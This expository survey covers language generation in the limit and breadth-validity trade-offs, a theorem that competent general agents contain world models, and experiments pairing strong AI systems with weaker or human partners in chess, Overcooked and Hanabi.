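Gold proved that this is impossible for many simple families, including the family of all languages that a DFA can describe. An example simplified from *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows why. The candidate languages are Z, which contains all the integers, and for each n = 0, 1, 2, … the language Pₙ, which contains all the integers from −n upward.

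The adversary starts counting up from 0. At some point the learner must name P₀, because P₀ would be the right answer if the adversary kept counting. As soon as the learner names it, the adversary lists −1 and then resumes counting upward until the learner names P₁. Then the adversary lists −2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to name the next Pₙ, the adversary counts upward forever and the learner has failed on Pₙ. Otherwise the adversary lists every integer, so the right answer is Z, but the learner has named a wrong candidate infinitely many times.

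Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which lists allow identification. Her condition, as stated in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026), is that every candidate must have a finite "tell-tale" set, meaning a set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. The number −n is a tell-tale for Pₙ. Z has none, because any finite set of integers fits inside some Pₙ. If Z were not on the list, the learner could name the smallest candidate that fits the examples. Every finite list allows identification, so the problem arises only when the list is infinite.

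### Producing a string instead of naming the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept the adversary but changed the learner's task. At each step, the learner now outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some step t* on, every output belongs to the true language K but is not among the strings Sₜ that the adversary has listed so far. They prove that for every countable list of infinite languages (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …), some learner succeeds whichever language the adversary picks and whatever order it lists the strings in.

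In the integers example, the learner can generate a number larger than any that has come up so far. That number is valid in every candidate, so the learner is right from the first step without having to identify the true candidate.

Other lists have no such safe choice. Suppose each candidate is an infinite sequence of evenly spaced numbers, such as 3, 7, 11 and so on, with an arbitrary finite set of extra numbers added. However many examples the learner has seen, they might all be extras, so no unseen number belongs to every candidate that fits. The learner can still succeed by adding the gap between the two largest examples to the largest. This may fail at first, but the adversary eventually runs out of extras. Soon afterwards the two largest examples both come from the evenly spaced sequence, so the number the learner generates does too.

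Generating from the first candidate until an example rules it out, then moving on to the next, does not work in general. If a candidate that contains K comes before K on the list, no example ever rules it out, so the learner never reaches K. With Z first on the list of integer languages, the learner would generate from Z forever, even if the true language were P₀ and half of the learner's outputs were invalid.

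The proof avoids this by comparing candidates with each other. Call a candidate consistent if it contains every example so far. Call it critical if it is consistent and also lies inside every consistent candidate that comes before it on the list. If two candidates are both critical, the later one must lie inside the earlier one. The critical candidates therefore form a chain:

Lₙ₁ ⊇ Lₙ₂ ⊇ Lₙ₃ ⊇ …

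Suppose the true language K is number z on the list. Only finitely many candidates come before it. If one of them doesn't contain all of K, the adversary must eventually list a string that it lacks, and the candidate is inconsistent from then on. Once all such candidates are inconsistent, every consistent candidate before K contains K, so K is critical and stays critical.

At step t, the learner considers the first t candidates, takes the last critical one, and outputs a string from it that the adversary hasn't listed. Once K is critical and t is at least z, the last critical candidate is either K or a later candidate in the chain, which lies inside K. Every output from then on is valid, although the learner never detects that it has reached this point.

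Suppose the integer languages are listed in the order Z, P₀, P₁, P₂, … and the smallest example so far is −5. P₀ to P₄ are inconsistent, while P₆ and later candidates are consistent but not critical, since they don't lie inside P₅. The learner therefore generates from P₅, provided it has looked that far down the list. If the true language is Z, this guess is wrong, and the learner will keep revising it as smaller numbers appear. But every Pₙ lies inside Z, so the outputs are valid even though the guesses are wrong.

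The guarantee amounts to soundness from some point on, which is the standard that Balogh and Jelasity's chess models all failed to meet.

### How much of the language the learner covers

A learner that names only larger and larger integers leaves out most of Z. It never names anything below the adversary's first number, and the adversary can make it skip more by making large jumps. If the adversary lists 10, a small number, 100, another small number, 1000 and so on, the learner names only 11, 12, 101, 102, 1001, 1002 and so on, a vanishing share of the integers.

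The learner can safely name any missing number above the smallest example it has seen. Any number below that is certainly valid if the truth is Z, but may not be if the truth is some Pₙ. If the learner never guesses below the smallest example, an adversary that lists the negative numbers in the order −1, −2, −3, … prevents it from naming any of them first. But the learner is allowed a finite number of mistakes, so each time a new smallest example appears, it can guess the number just below, once. If the truth is Pₙ, new smallest examples appear only finitely often, so the mistakes stop. If the truth is Z, the learner can keep guessing forever and is never wrong.

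The general learner in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof gives up breadth to make its outputs valid. Because it can't tell when it has gone far enough down the chain, it may keep going and generate from ever thinner parts of the true language. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. Early on, the learner instead generates from candidates that are too broad, which resembles hallucination.

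Requiring full breadth brings back much of the difficulty of identification. If a learner can produce every string in K and no others, its set of possible outputs identifies the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study learners that receive random examples instead of an adversary's list. They prove that for most lists of candidate languages, no learner in a large class, which includes models based on next-token prediction, can achieve both validity and full breadth, even as the number of examples grows without limit. The distinction between validity and full breadth is much like the one between soundness and recovering the world. They also show that a learner can achieve both for every countable list if it also receives examples of invalid strings.

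Partial breadth turns out to be much easier. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the strings of K in a fixed order and ask what fraction of the first N the learner ever produces. The lower density is the limit of the lowest values this fraction keeps returning to as N grows:

lower density = lim inf (N → ∞) |O ∩ {k₁, …, k_N}| / N

Here O is the set of the learner's valid outputs and k₁, k₂, … are the strings of K in order. No learner can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows K, because the adversary can always take the first string that neither player has used. The original learner scores zero on some lists, but Kleinberg and Wei found one that always achieves at least 1/8. Later that year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this guarantee to the maximum, 1/2. It also let the adversary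 leave out strings permanently. If the listed strings have lower density α in K, the learner can still guarantee α/2.

The learner's outputs can be broad even when its current guess about the language is very poor. Kleinberg and Wei consider learners that name a candidate language at each step and must eventually name only candidates contained in the true language, K. One such learner names K itself infinitely often. But on some lists, every such learner must also keep naming candidates that cover an arbitrarily small share of K.

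### Holes, errors and memory

A learner with an overall density of 1/2 can still leave large gaps. Even a learner with density 1 can do so. For example, one might produce every positive integer except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k for each k. These gaps are rare enough that the density is 1, but they grow longer without limit. If nearby numbers stand for related sentences, each gap could be a topic or style that the learner never produces.

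In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) measure what share of the strings in each long stretch a learner produces. They prove that for some lists of candidate languages, every learner that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily long stretches almost empty. So a narrow range of outputs isn't always a sign of bad design.

Whether this happens depends on how the candidates approximate each other. In the integers example, Z is a limit of the smaller candidates because any finite set of examples from Z also fits some Pₙ. More complicated lists have limits of limits, and so on. If the strings lie along a line and there are finitely many layers of limits, a learner can cover half of every long stretch in the limit. The integers example meets this condition because Z is its only limit.

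*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives the exact optimum for strings on a line. The optimum can be any value from 0 to 1/2, depending on the true language and the rest of the list, and a single learner achieves it for every language on the list. This is not always possible when each string has two or more coordinates, as in the numerical representations that language models use. A learner that achieves the optimum for one language may then have to fall short of it for another, so its designer has to choose which languages to prioritize.

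All these learners eventually stop making mistakes, but *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies learners that may keep making some. For every combination of density and error rate, it finds a list of candidates for which a learner can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. It is still an open question when a learner can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

The learners in the earlier results also remember every example. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can generate from any countable list while remembering only the current example. The learner has to output an infinite set of strings at each step instead of a single string, and the adversary may repeat each string only finitely often.

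The lack of memory limits breadth more. For a list of five languages, a learner without memory can guarantee at best that its output set will cover a sixth of the true language infinitely often. Remembering a fixed number of the most recent examples doesn't improve this, because the adversary can fill the learner's memory with uninformative ones. But a learner that chooses which examples to keep can guarantee covering a third of the language by keeping one example, half by keeping two, and all of it by keeping three.

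### Agents that can pursue many goals

A theorem from Google DeepMind seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can't be competent at a wide enough range of goals unless its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. An action may have several outcomes, so Pₛₛ′(a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A world model is an estimate P̂ₛₛ′(a) of these probabilities. This differs from the encoded boards in Othello-GPT, which represent the current state but don't by themselves predict what an action will do.

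The agent chooses its actions, without randomness, from the history so far and a goal. A goal can have several parts to complete in order, and it can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The number of parts in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. For n greater than 1, its choices then determine estimates that satisfy

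|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √( 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof extracts the estimates from the agent's choices between either-or goals, without looking inside the agent. As a simplified example, suppose a stiff door opens on 60% of pushes. The agent must push it 100 times and choose in advance between two targets: the door opens more than 30 times, or it opens 30 times or fewer. A competent agent will choose the first. If we raise the threshold from 30, the agent will switch to the second target somewhere near 60, and the switching point reveals the probability.

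For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound is 0.1 both for an agent that performs optimally on goals with 51 parts and for one that achieves half the optimal success rate on goals with 101 parts. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound for the optimal agent with 51-part goals is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. If every action has only one possible outcome, as on a street map, the bound is zero for any n above 1 and any δ below 1.

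Richens and colleagues prove, however, that when every one of an agent's goals concerns only the state immediately after its first action, even optimal choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. It also requires competence at a smaller set of goals, each made up of only two alternatives.

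In the theorem, an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that someone could calculate the probabilities from its choices. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. It applies to any agent that is competent enough, whatever its design, so a huge table with the right action for every history and goal would also contain a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, however, deny that their tic-tac-toe table has one.

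### Why both theorems can be true

The learner in the generation game chooses what to say, but other people set the agent's goals. Suppose we ask the learner in the integers example to name a valid number below −50, or to say that there isn't one. Naming ever larger numbers doesn't help here. If the learner could answer correctly for every threshold, we could tell from its answers which candidate is true. Gold's result implies that no learner that sees only valid examples can eventually answer all such requests correctly.

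The generation game doesn't include requests like this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also consider a version in which the adversary supplies the beginning of each string, as a user does with a prompt. But their main result for that version assumes that every candidate contains arbitrarily long strings with that beginning, so the adversary can't use a prompt to ask which candidate is true.

The theorems also differ in their assumptions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove what a learner can achieve when it knows only a list of candidates. Richens and colleagues assume the agent is already competent, without explaining how it became so, and prove what its choices must reveal. Their theorem doesn't cover narrow agents. For example, each request to the taxi route-finder names a single destination, which is a goal of depth one, so the route-finder's good routes don't guarantee that it has an accurate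 map.

Exact next-token prediction recovers the world, but a learner can still generate correctly without identifying its world, because the generation game requires it to find only one valid string at each step.

### Transformers trained on finite data

The generation theorem can't be used to predict when a trained model will stop making mistakes. It guarantees that a suitable learner reaches t*, but the learner can't recognize that moment, and a model trained on a finite dataset may not have reached it. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, study how many different examples a learner needs. For some lists of candidate languages, a single number is enough for every language on the list. For every countable list, there is a learner whose number depends on the true language but not on the order of the examples. These results don't give a number for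 English or chess, and transformers aren't trained by the procedures in the proofs.

Real data may also break the assumption that the true language is on the list. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju drop this assumption and let the examples come from any probability distribution. They prove that for every learner, some distribution makes its output almost always invalid at infinitely many sample sizes. For finite lists, they restore a good guarantee by assuming only that every string in at least one candidate language can appear in the data. The negative result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that language models must fail on ordinary text.

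Gold's theorem also can't explain the false streets in the taxi models' maps. Manhattan's intersections allow a huge but finite number of possible street maps, and a learner can identify the right one from a finite list if it eventually sees every valid trip. The shortest-path training set doesn't include every valid trip. Random walks come much closer to doing so, but the model trained on them still made mistakes.

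Before applying the theorem of Richens and colleagues to a trained transformer, we would have to show that the transformer is competent at a wide range of multi-part goals. Good results on the usual test would not show this, because the test may cover only a narrow set of goals. Even if the model is competent, the bound allows large relative errors about rare events, which a user may encounter only after something has gone wrong.

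## A strong chess engine with a weaker partner

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, has the rules built in and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It is not a language model. Its estimate of the chance of winning from a position is right only if a player as strong as Leela makes all the later moves. This assumption is reasonable in an ordinary game but false when a weaker partner makes some of the moves, the situation Kleinberg asked about in his ICML abstract. Leela's assumption about who moves next is then wrong, although its model of chess is still correct.

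### Two ways to share a game

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* tests strong engines in two team versions of chess, where each team has one strong player and one weak one. In "tag team", a fair coin flip before each move decides which partner makes it. In "hand-and-brain", which people also play, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with a piece of that type.

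The weak player on both teams is Maia, a neural network trained to predict the move a person would make, including mistakes. The main experiments use a version that imitates players rated about 1100. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win.

A weakened engine would be a poor substitute for Maia, because it can lose as often as a person does while making quite different mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which Kleinberg co-wrote, compared human moves with those Stockfish chose when limited to different search depths. Stockfish chose the same move as the person only 33% to 41% of the time, and weakening it didn't consistently raise or lower that rate. The version that looked one move ahead matched people more often than the version that looked five ahead,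 but less often than the one that looked 15 ahead.

### Three ways to allow for a partner

The researchers built three agents to replace Leela as the strong partner. The first searches a tree of possible continuations, as Leela does, but its tree includes the moves Maia would make.

The second agent looks only a short way ahead. For each move it could make, it considers who might move next, predicts what each of those players would do, and averages the chances of winning from the resulting positions. In tag team, if the look-ahead covers one move by each team, there are four equally likely pairs of players. The score of a move a is then

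score(a) = ¼ Σᵢ Σⱼ E[V(sᵢⱼ)]

Here i is the strong or weak opponent, j is the strong or weak member of the agent's own team, sᵢⱼ is the position after both have moved, and V is the estimated chance of winning from that position.

The third agent learns by self-play, without explicit calculation of this kind. It plays many games with Maia as its partner, and training makes the moves that win those games more likely.

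In tag team, the look-ahead agent and Maia scored 66.5% against Leela and another copy of Maia. When the agent played alone against Leela in ordinary chess, it scored only 14%. The agent is therefore about 315 Elo points weaker than Leela as a player, but its team is about 120 points stronger than Leela's. Some of its weakness in ordinary chess may come from looking only a short way ahead.

The gains were smaller in hand-and-brain, where the look-ahead and self-play agents each scored between 55.0% and 56.5%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.

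### A good move with one safe reply

An invented position shows how a weaker player can be the better partner. Suppose a strong engine must choose between a sharp move and a quiet one, and the opponent's answer to either is forced. After the sharp move, the engine's team has an 80% chance of winning if it finds the only safe reply, and 20% otherwise. After the quiet move, most replies are good and give the team a 70% chance, and the rest give it 60%. A strong player always finds the best reply. The weak partner finds the safe reply after the sharp move 30% of the time, and a good reply after the quiet one 90% of the time.

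| | Sharp move | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if the strong partner moves next | 80% | 70% |
| Chance of winning if the weak partner moves next | 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% | 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 60% = 69% |
| Average, with a fair coin | 59% | 69.5% |

Leela would choose the sharp move because it compares 80% with 70%, but the quiet move is better for the team by more than ten percentage points. The sharp move would be the right choice only if the weak partner found the safe reply at least 65% of the time.

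In hand-and-brain, the same problem arises within a single move. Suppose the best move is a queen move, every other queen move loses, and all the knight moves are fairly good. A strong partner that names the piece it would move itself will say "queen", and the weak partner may then choose a losing move, so the strong partner would do better to say "knight".

If an analyst used the strong engine's estimates to grade the tag-team example, the quiet move would count as a mistake that cost ten points. The weak partner would then lose one point on average, compared with 42 after the sharp move. The real games follow this pattern, though much less dramatically:

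| Average loss of win probability per move, in percentage points | Strong partner | Maia |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead agent's team | 1.37 | 3.37 |
| Leela's team | 1.16 | 4.21 |

The look-ahead agent loses 0.21 points more per move than Leela, but its partner loses 0.84 points less per move than Leela's partner. Each player makes about half of its team's moves, so the look-ahead team loses about 2.37 points per move and Leela's team loses about 2.69.

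### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

The difference of 0.84 points partly reflects how much the look-ahead agent helps its partner, but it may also reflect moves chosen to cause trouble for Leela's partner, which has to answer them. In the formula above, a move can score highly because the agent's own partner will handle the next position well or because the weak opponent will handle it badly.

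Strong human players do the second of these deliberately. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) points out that two positions can both be draws with perfect play, even though a grandmaster would never go wrong in one and would struggle to survive in the other. An engine advising one person against another could win more often if it knew which positions people find difficult.

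To separate the two effects, the researchers tested one version of the look-ahead agent that only helps its partner and one that only tricks the weak opponent. The helping version scored 57.0%, the tricking version 62.5%, and the full agent 66.5%. Measured from 50%, the two versions gain 7.0 and 12.5 points, which add up to more than the full agent's 16.5, so the gains must overlap. More of the advantage seems to come from tricking than from helping.

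Outside games, there is usually no weak opponent to trick, so this kind of design can gain only by helping its partner, as a route-finder does when it gives a nervous driver easier roads. That makes 57.0% a better indication than 66.5% of what the design might achieve there. The lower figure is still enough to show that Leela leaves its partner in needlessly difficult positions.

### Predicting what the partner will miss

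All three agents rely on information about how the weak player behaves, and their advantage shrinks when that player changes. With models of 23 individual players as partners, the median score was 53.3%, or a lead of about 23 Elo points. With a weak version of Stockfish, the agents had no advantage. They seem to have adapted to Maia's particular mistakes, or at least to human-like ones, instead of learning to play moves that any weaker player could follow up.

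Since then, models of human players have become more flexible. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2 as a single network that covers 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It receives the position and both players' ratings, so its prediction for the same position can change with the ratings. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-2's successor, Maia-3, the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. A strong agent could use a model like this to adjust to a partner's rating.

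Adapting to one person is harder. According to *Matilda*, fine-tuning Maia on an individual's games improves its predictions by four or five percentage points, but this takes at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the original Maia often predicts better. Few people have played that many recorded games, and hardly anyone has a comparable record of, say, medical decisions or driving.

It would be convenient to judge how hard a move is to follow up without a model of the partner. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to do this using only an engine's evaluations. The method takes the engine's best line for the next eight moves, counting each side's moves separately. At each step, it estimates the probability of finding the best move as

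p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the gap in value between the best move and the second best, and Δ₀ is the smallest gap that a player can reliably notice. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at a whole pawn for beginners and a tenth of a pawn for experts. The difficulty of the line is its entropy, the sum of −log₂ p over the eight steps, which lies between 0 and 8 bits. In positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship, the average for beginners was between 6 and 7 bits, while experts were often below 4. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have little practical value for weaker players.

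The conclusion is plausible, but the measure does not capture the danger in the invented position. If the only safe reply is worth three pawns more than any other, the formula gives a beginner a 95% chance of finding it, and the step adds 0.07 bits. That probability is about right for an obvious recapture but far too high for a quiet move that beginners never consider. When two moves are equally good, the formula adds a full bit, the maximum, even though either choice is fine. Predicting whether a partner will find a reply requires knowing what such players do in similar positions, which Maia learns from their games.

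Even Maia may not predict the weaker partner's moves well in every position that matters. It learned from games between people, and when an engine makes half the moves, a game can reach positions that players rated 1100 rarely see. As with the taxi models after a detour, good predictions in ordinary games don't guarantee good predictions in those positions.

### Handing a position to a person

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* includes no human players, and there seems to be no published test of its agents with people. The closest experiment is in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, where Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) asked which single move an engine should make for a person who will play the rest of the game alone.

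Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected result of making move a in position s if all later moves follow π, a policy (a rule for choosing moves). Stockfish approximates the best move under optimal play, π*. Narayanan and colleagues instead choose the move with the highest Q^π for π_H, the policy of a human at a given rating. If the engine makes only one move, this choice is best by definition, provided the model of the human is right. They estimated π_H and its expected results by fine-tuning a Leela network on 256 million positions from people's online games.

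In simulations from 500,000 positions, this human-aware move led to better results than Stockfish's move at every rating. The difference was over two percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400. The researchers also let the engine step in repeatedly. For players rated 800, the human-aware moves did better than Stockfish's even when they replaced up to half of the player's moves. For players rated 2400, they did better only up to about 5%, after which Stockfish's moves did better. When the engine steps in often, the human-aware method makes the opposite mistake from Leela's, because it assumes the person will make all the later moves.

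For the test with people, the researchers recruited 20 players from chess clubs. Detecting differences as small as those in the simulations would have taken tens of thousands of games, so they chose 100 positions where the model predicted that the human-aware move would do at least 20 percentage points better than either Stockfish's move or the simulated human's. Each participant played 30 games, ten starting after the human-aware move, ten after Stockfish's move, and ten after the move a person had originally played.

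For players rated below 2000, the human-aware move produced significantly better results than either alternative. At the lowest level, it beat Stockfish's move by more than 35 points, well above the model's prediction. Among the strongest players, there was no difference between the two moves. Apparently, these players could follow up Stockfish's moves better than the model predicted, while weaker players were worse at it than predicted.

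This supports the main idea that the best move for a weaker player can differ from the best move on the board, but we can't infer from it how often the difference matters in an ordinary game, because the positions were chosen to make the difference large. The participants also never had to decide whether to trust the engine, since they saw the board only after the move.

The experiment also doesn't separate helping the partner from tricking the opponent. The opponent in every game was the researchers' own model of human play, which they also used to choose the human-aware moves. Some of those moves may have worked because the model predicted its own mistakes. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the predicted advantage was just as large for the strongest players, and it disappeared when they took over. A test against a strong opponent, who would make few mistakes to exploit,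 could show how much of the benefit comes from helping the partner.

All these comparisons are between one helper and another. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person does better with help than alone, from synergy, where the team also does better than the AI alone. Narayanan and colleagues tested augmentation. Synergy is a much higher standard in chess, and Leela would surely do better alone than with Maia making half the moves.

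Synergy may still be possible if something other than a coin flip decides who moves. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) simulated teams in which a separate network learned when to use Maia's move and when to use Leela's, and found a high potential for synergy even though Leela is much stronger. In that design, however, Maia never has to play on from a position it handles badly, because the network can give the next move back to Leela.

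### People who share a game with Maia

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand-and-brain experiment in which 21 people, rated from 400 to 2200, played a whole game with an engine as their partner. The engine was a version of Maia that plays at a rating of 1500. Before every move, the participant chose whether to name the piece or make the move. The opponent was a computer player rated close to the participant.

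The teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four, a score of 71%. The participants didn't play any games alone or with another engine, so we can't tell how much Maia contributed. For the weakest participants, a partner rated 1500 was also far stronger than the opponent.

The researchers chose Maia partly because its human-like errors should make its decisions easier to interpret. Yet on scales from 0 to 6, participants gave it average ratings of only 3.0 for trust, 2.4 for team cohesion and 2.7 for satisfaction. Allie, another engine designed to play like a human, also puzzles some of its opponents. One player quoted in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) called it very close to human but said that some of its moves seemed to have no clear plan behind them.

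Several of Nargund and colleagues' participants adapted to Maia, as the adapted agents do. One preferred to name the piece because this left the AI fewer moves that it "could screw up in". Another found naming the piece tiring because it required "double thinking", first about which piece to move and then about what the AI might do with it. Under time pressure, that player went back to letting Maia name the piece.

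They also had to work out how good their partner was, since the researchers had told them only that it was an AI. Maia was imitating an average club player throughout. Some participants assumed at first that it was stronger than they were, and changed their minds after one or two bad moves. Two concluded that it could play well but was sometimes choosing not to, and one of them became convinced that it was getting worse on purpose.

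## People paired with AI in kitchens, card games, mazes and medical advice

A strong chess engine can make a poor teammate because it chooses moves as if everyone played as well as it does. Researchers have looked for similar problems by pairing AI systems with people in a cooking game, a card game, mazes and medical decisions. In each case, we can compare how the system did alone with how the pair did. If the pair did worse, the system may have relied on a wrong model of its partner, the person may have left out information the system needed, or the cause may be something nobody measured.

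None of these experiments directly measures a system's internal world model, so a poor result for a person and an AI together doesn't show that the AI was wrong about the kitchen, the cards, the maze or the illness. The AI working "alone" also means different things across the experiments. The cooking and card games need two players, so the comparison is with a team of two programs. In the mazes, the model controlled the only figure, and in the medical trial it received the full description of the case.

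### Cooks trained with copies of themselves

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collide and one where neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

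Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves had already beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games. In those games, an agent can safely expect perfect play because its opponent's mistakes can only help it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent in a competitive game picks a move that earns 3 points against perfect play, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent picks a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but it gets 1, the worst possible result, if the partner doesn't.

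To test this, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them into two halves. They trained one network to imitate the people in the first half and another to imitate those in the second. A "human-aware" agent then learned to cook with the first imitator as its partner, while other agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a small group of similar agents. The researchers tested all of these agents with the second imitator as their partner. The agents trained without human data scored very well with each other but much worse with the second imitator. The human-aware agent scored higher with it than they did.

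The researchers recruited 60 people online, and each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The paper shows the average scores only in a chart, where the human-aware agent did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the agent from the small group (p < 0.01). This analysis excludes 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent is not quite significant (p = 0.06).

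The self-play agents' mistakes suggest that they expected a partner like themselves. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually expected everyone to go round in one particular direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The self-play agents also predicted people's next moves poorly, while the imitators predicted them fairly well.

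Unfamiliar situations could cause the same mistakes, though. A self-play agent rarely sees the bottom pot in use during training, so a person who fills it puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, much as a detour does to the taxi models. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the imitator may have been a useful training partner only because its erratic play led to more varied situations, not because it resembled a person.

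Another of their experiments largely avoids this problem because it used a planner that has the kitchen's rules built in and can plan from any situation, familiar or not. After every step, the planner recalculates a nearly optimal joint plan for both cooks. It still did far worse with the test partner than with a copy of itself, apparently because its plans assumed that the partner would move as efficiently as possible. When the planner received an exact model of the test partner, the team's score improved. This is clearer evidence of a wrong assumption about the partner than the main experiment provides, although it covers only two kitchens and no real people. The planner also got stuck in loops when it used the first imitator as its model of the second, so the assumption may have to be quite accurate.

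The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with real people than with the test partner. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn an agent's habits and work around them, for example by staying out of its preferred path. If so, a team's score can hide some of the agent's mistakes because the person makes up for them.

### Training with more varied partners

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes several later methods that try to prepare agents for partners they have never met. Other-Play aims to stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions that a new partner couldn't guess. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with many self-play agents, including copies saved early in their training, when they still played badly. The agent worked well with people in Overcooked, although its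 training used no human data.

A range of skill levels doesn't cover everything people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead tries to cover the different conventions people might follow. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to score higher than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045).

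Simmons and colleagues train agents with simulated partners that have human-like reaction times and limited perception. The task is to land a spacecraft, with one partner controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The researchers have planned a study with people but have not yet reported its results.

### What a hint means in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players can see each other's cards but not their own. Together they try to build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by naming a colour or number and pointing to all the matching cards in the partner's hand. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses a life, and the third such mistake ends the game.

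Literally, a hint such as "these two cards are red" says only which cards are red and which aren't. But a person may also wonder why their partner gave that hint now, and conclude that one of the red cards is ready to play. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much difference this kind of meaning makes. For every card someone plays, they calculate the chance that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Then they compare the average with what happened:

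convention gap = average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate

In their example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. The cards visible elsewhere leave eight equally likely possibilities, of which one is a red 2 and two are blue 4s. Based only on the literal content of the hints, the chance of failure is therefore 5/8. If people play many cards like this and nearly all succeed, the hints must have conveyed more than their literal content.

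Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what has happened in the game, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal content. Every arrangement of the deck that fits the game so far is then equally likely, so the literal odds are the true odds and no way of choosing cards can beat them on average. If the first two conditions hold, a gap therefore means that the partner's choices carried extra information. The gap doesn't measure how much information there was or show that the player consciously worked it out.

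The researchers applied the measure to recorded games between people, recorded games between people and three programs from a 2017 study, and their own simulations of games between programs:

| Who played the cards | Literal chance of failure | Actual failure rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People, with the program Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
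| People, with the program Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People, with the program Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Programs, with another program | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

All these programs follow rules that their programmers wrote. Outer gives hints that tell the person something new. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person, and Full also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard a card.

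Judging by the literal odds, people took similar risks with all three programs, but their plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The 2017 study assigned a program at random for each game, so differences in skill between players don't explain this. Among people who had played with both Outer and one of the others, the gap between their success rate and the literal odds was still 16 to 20 points smaller with Outer. Two participants made 53% of the plays, but leaving them out hardly changes the comparison.

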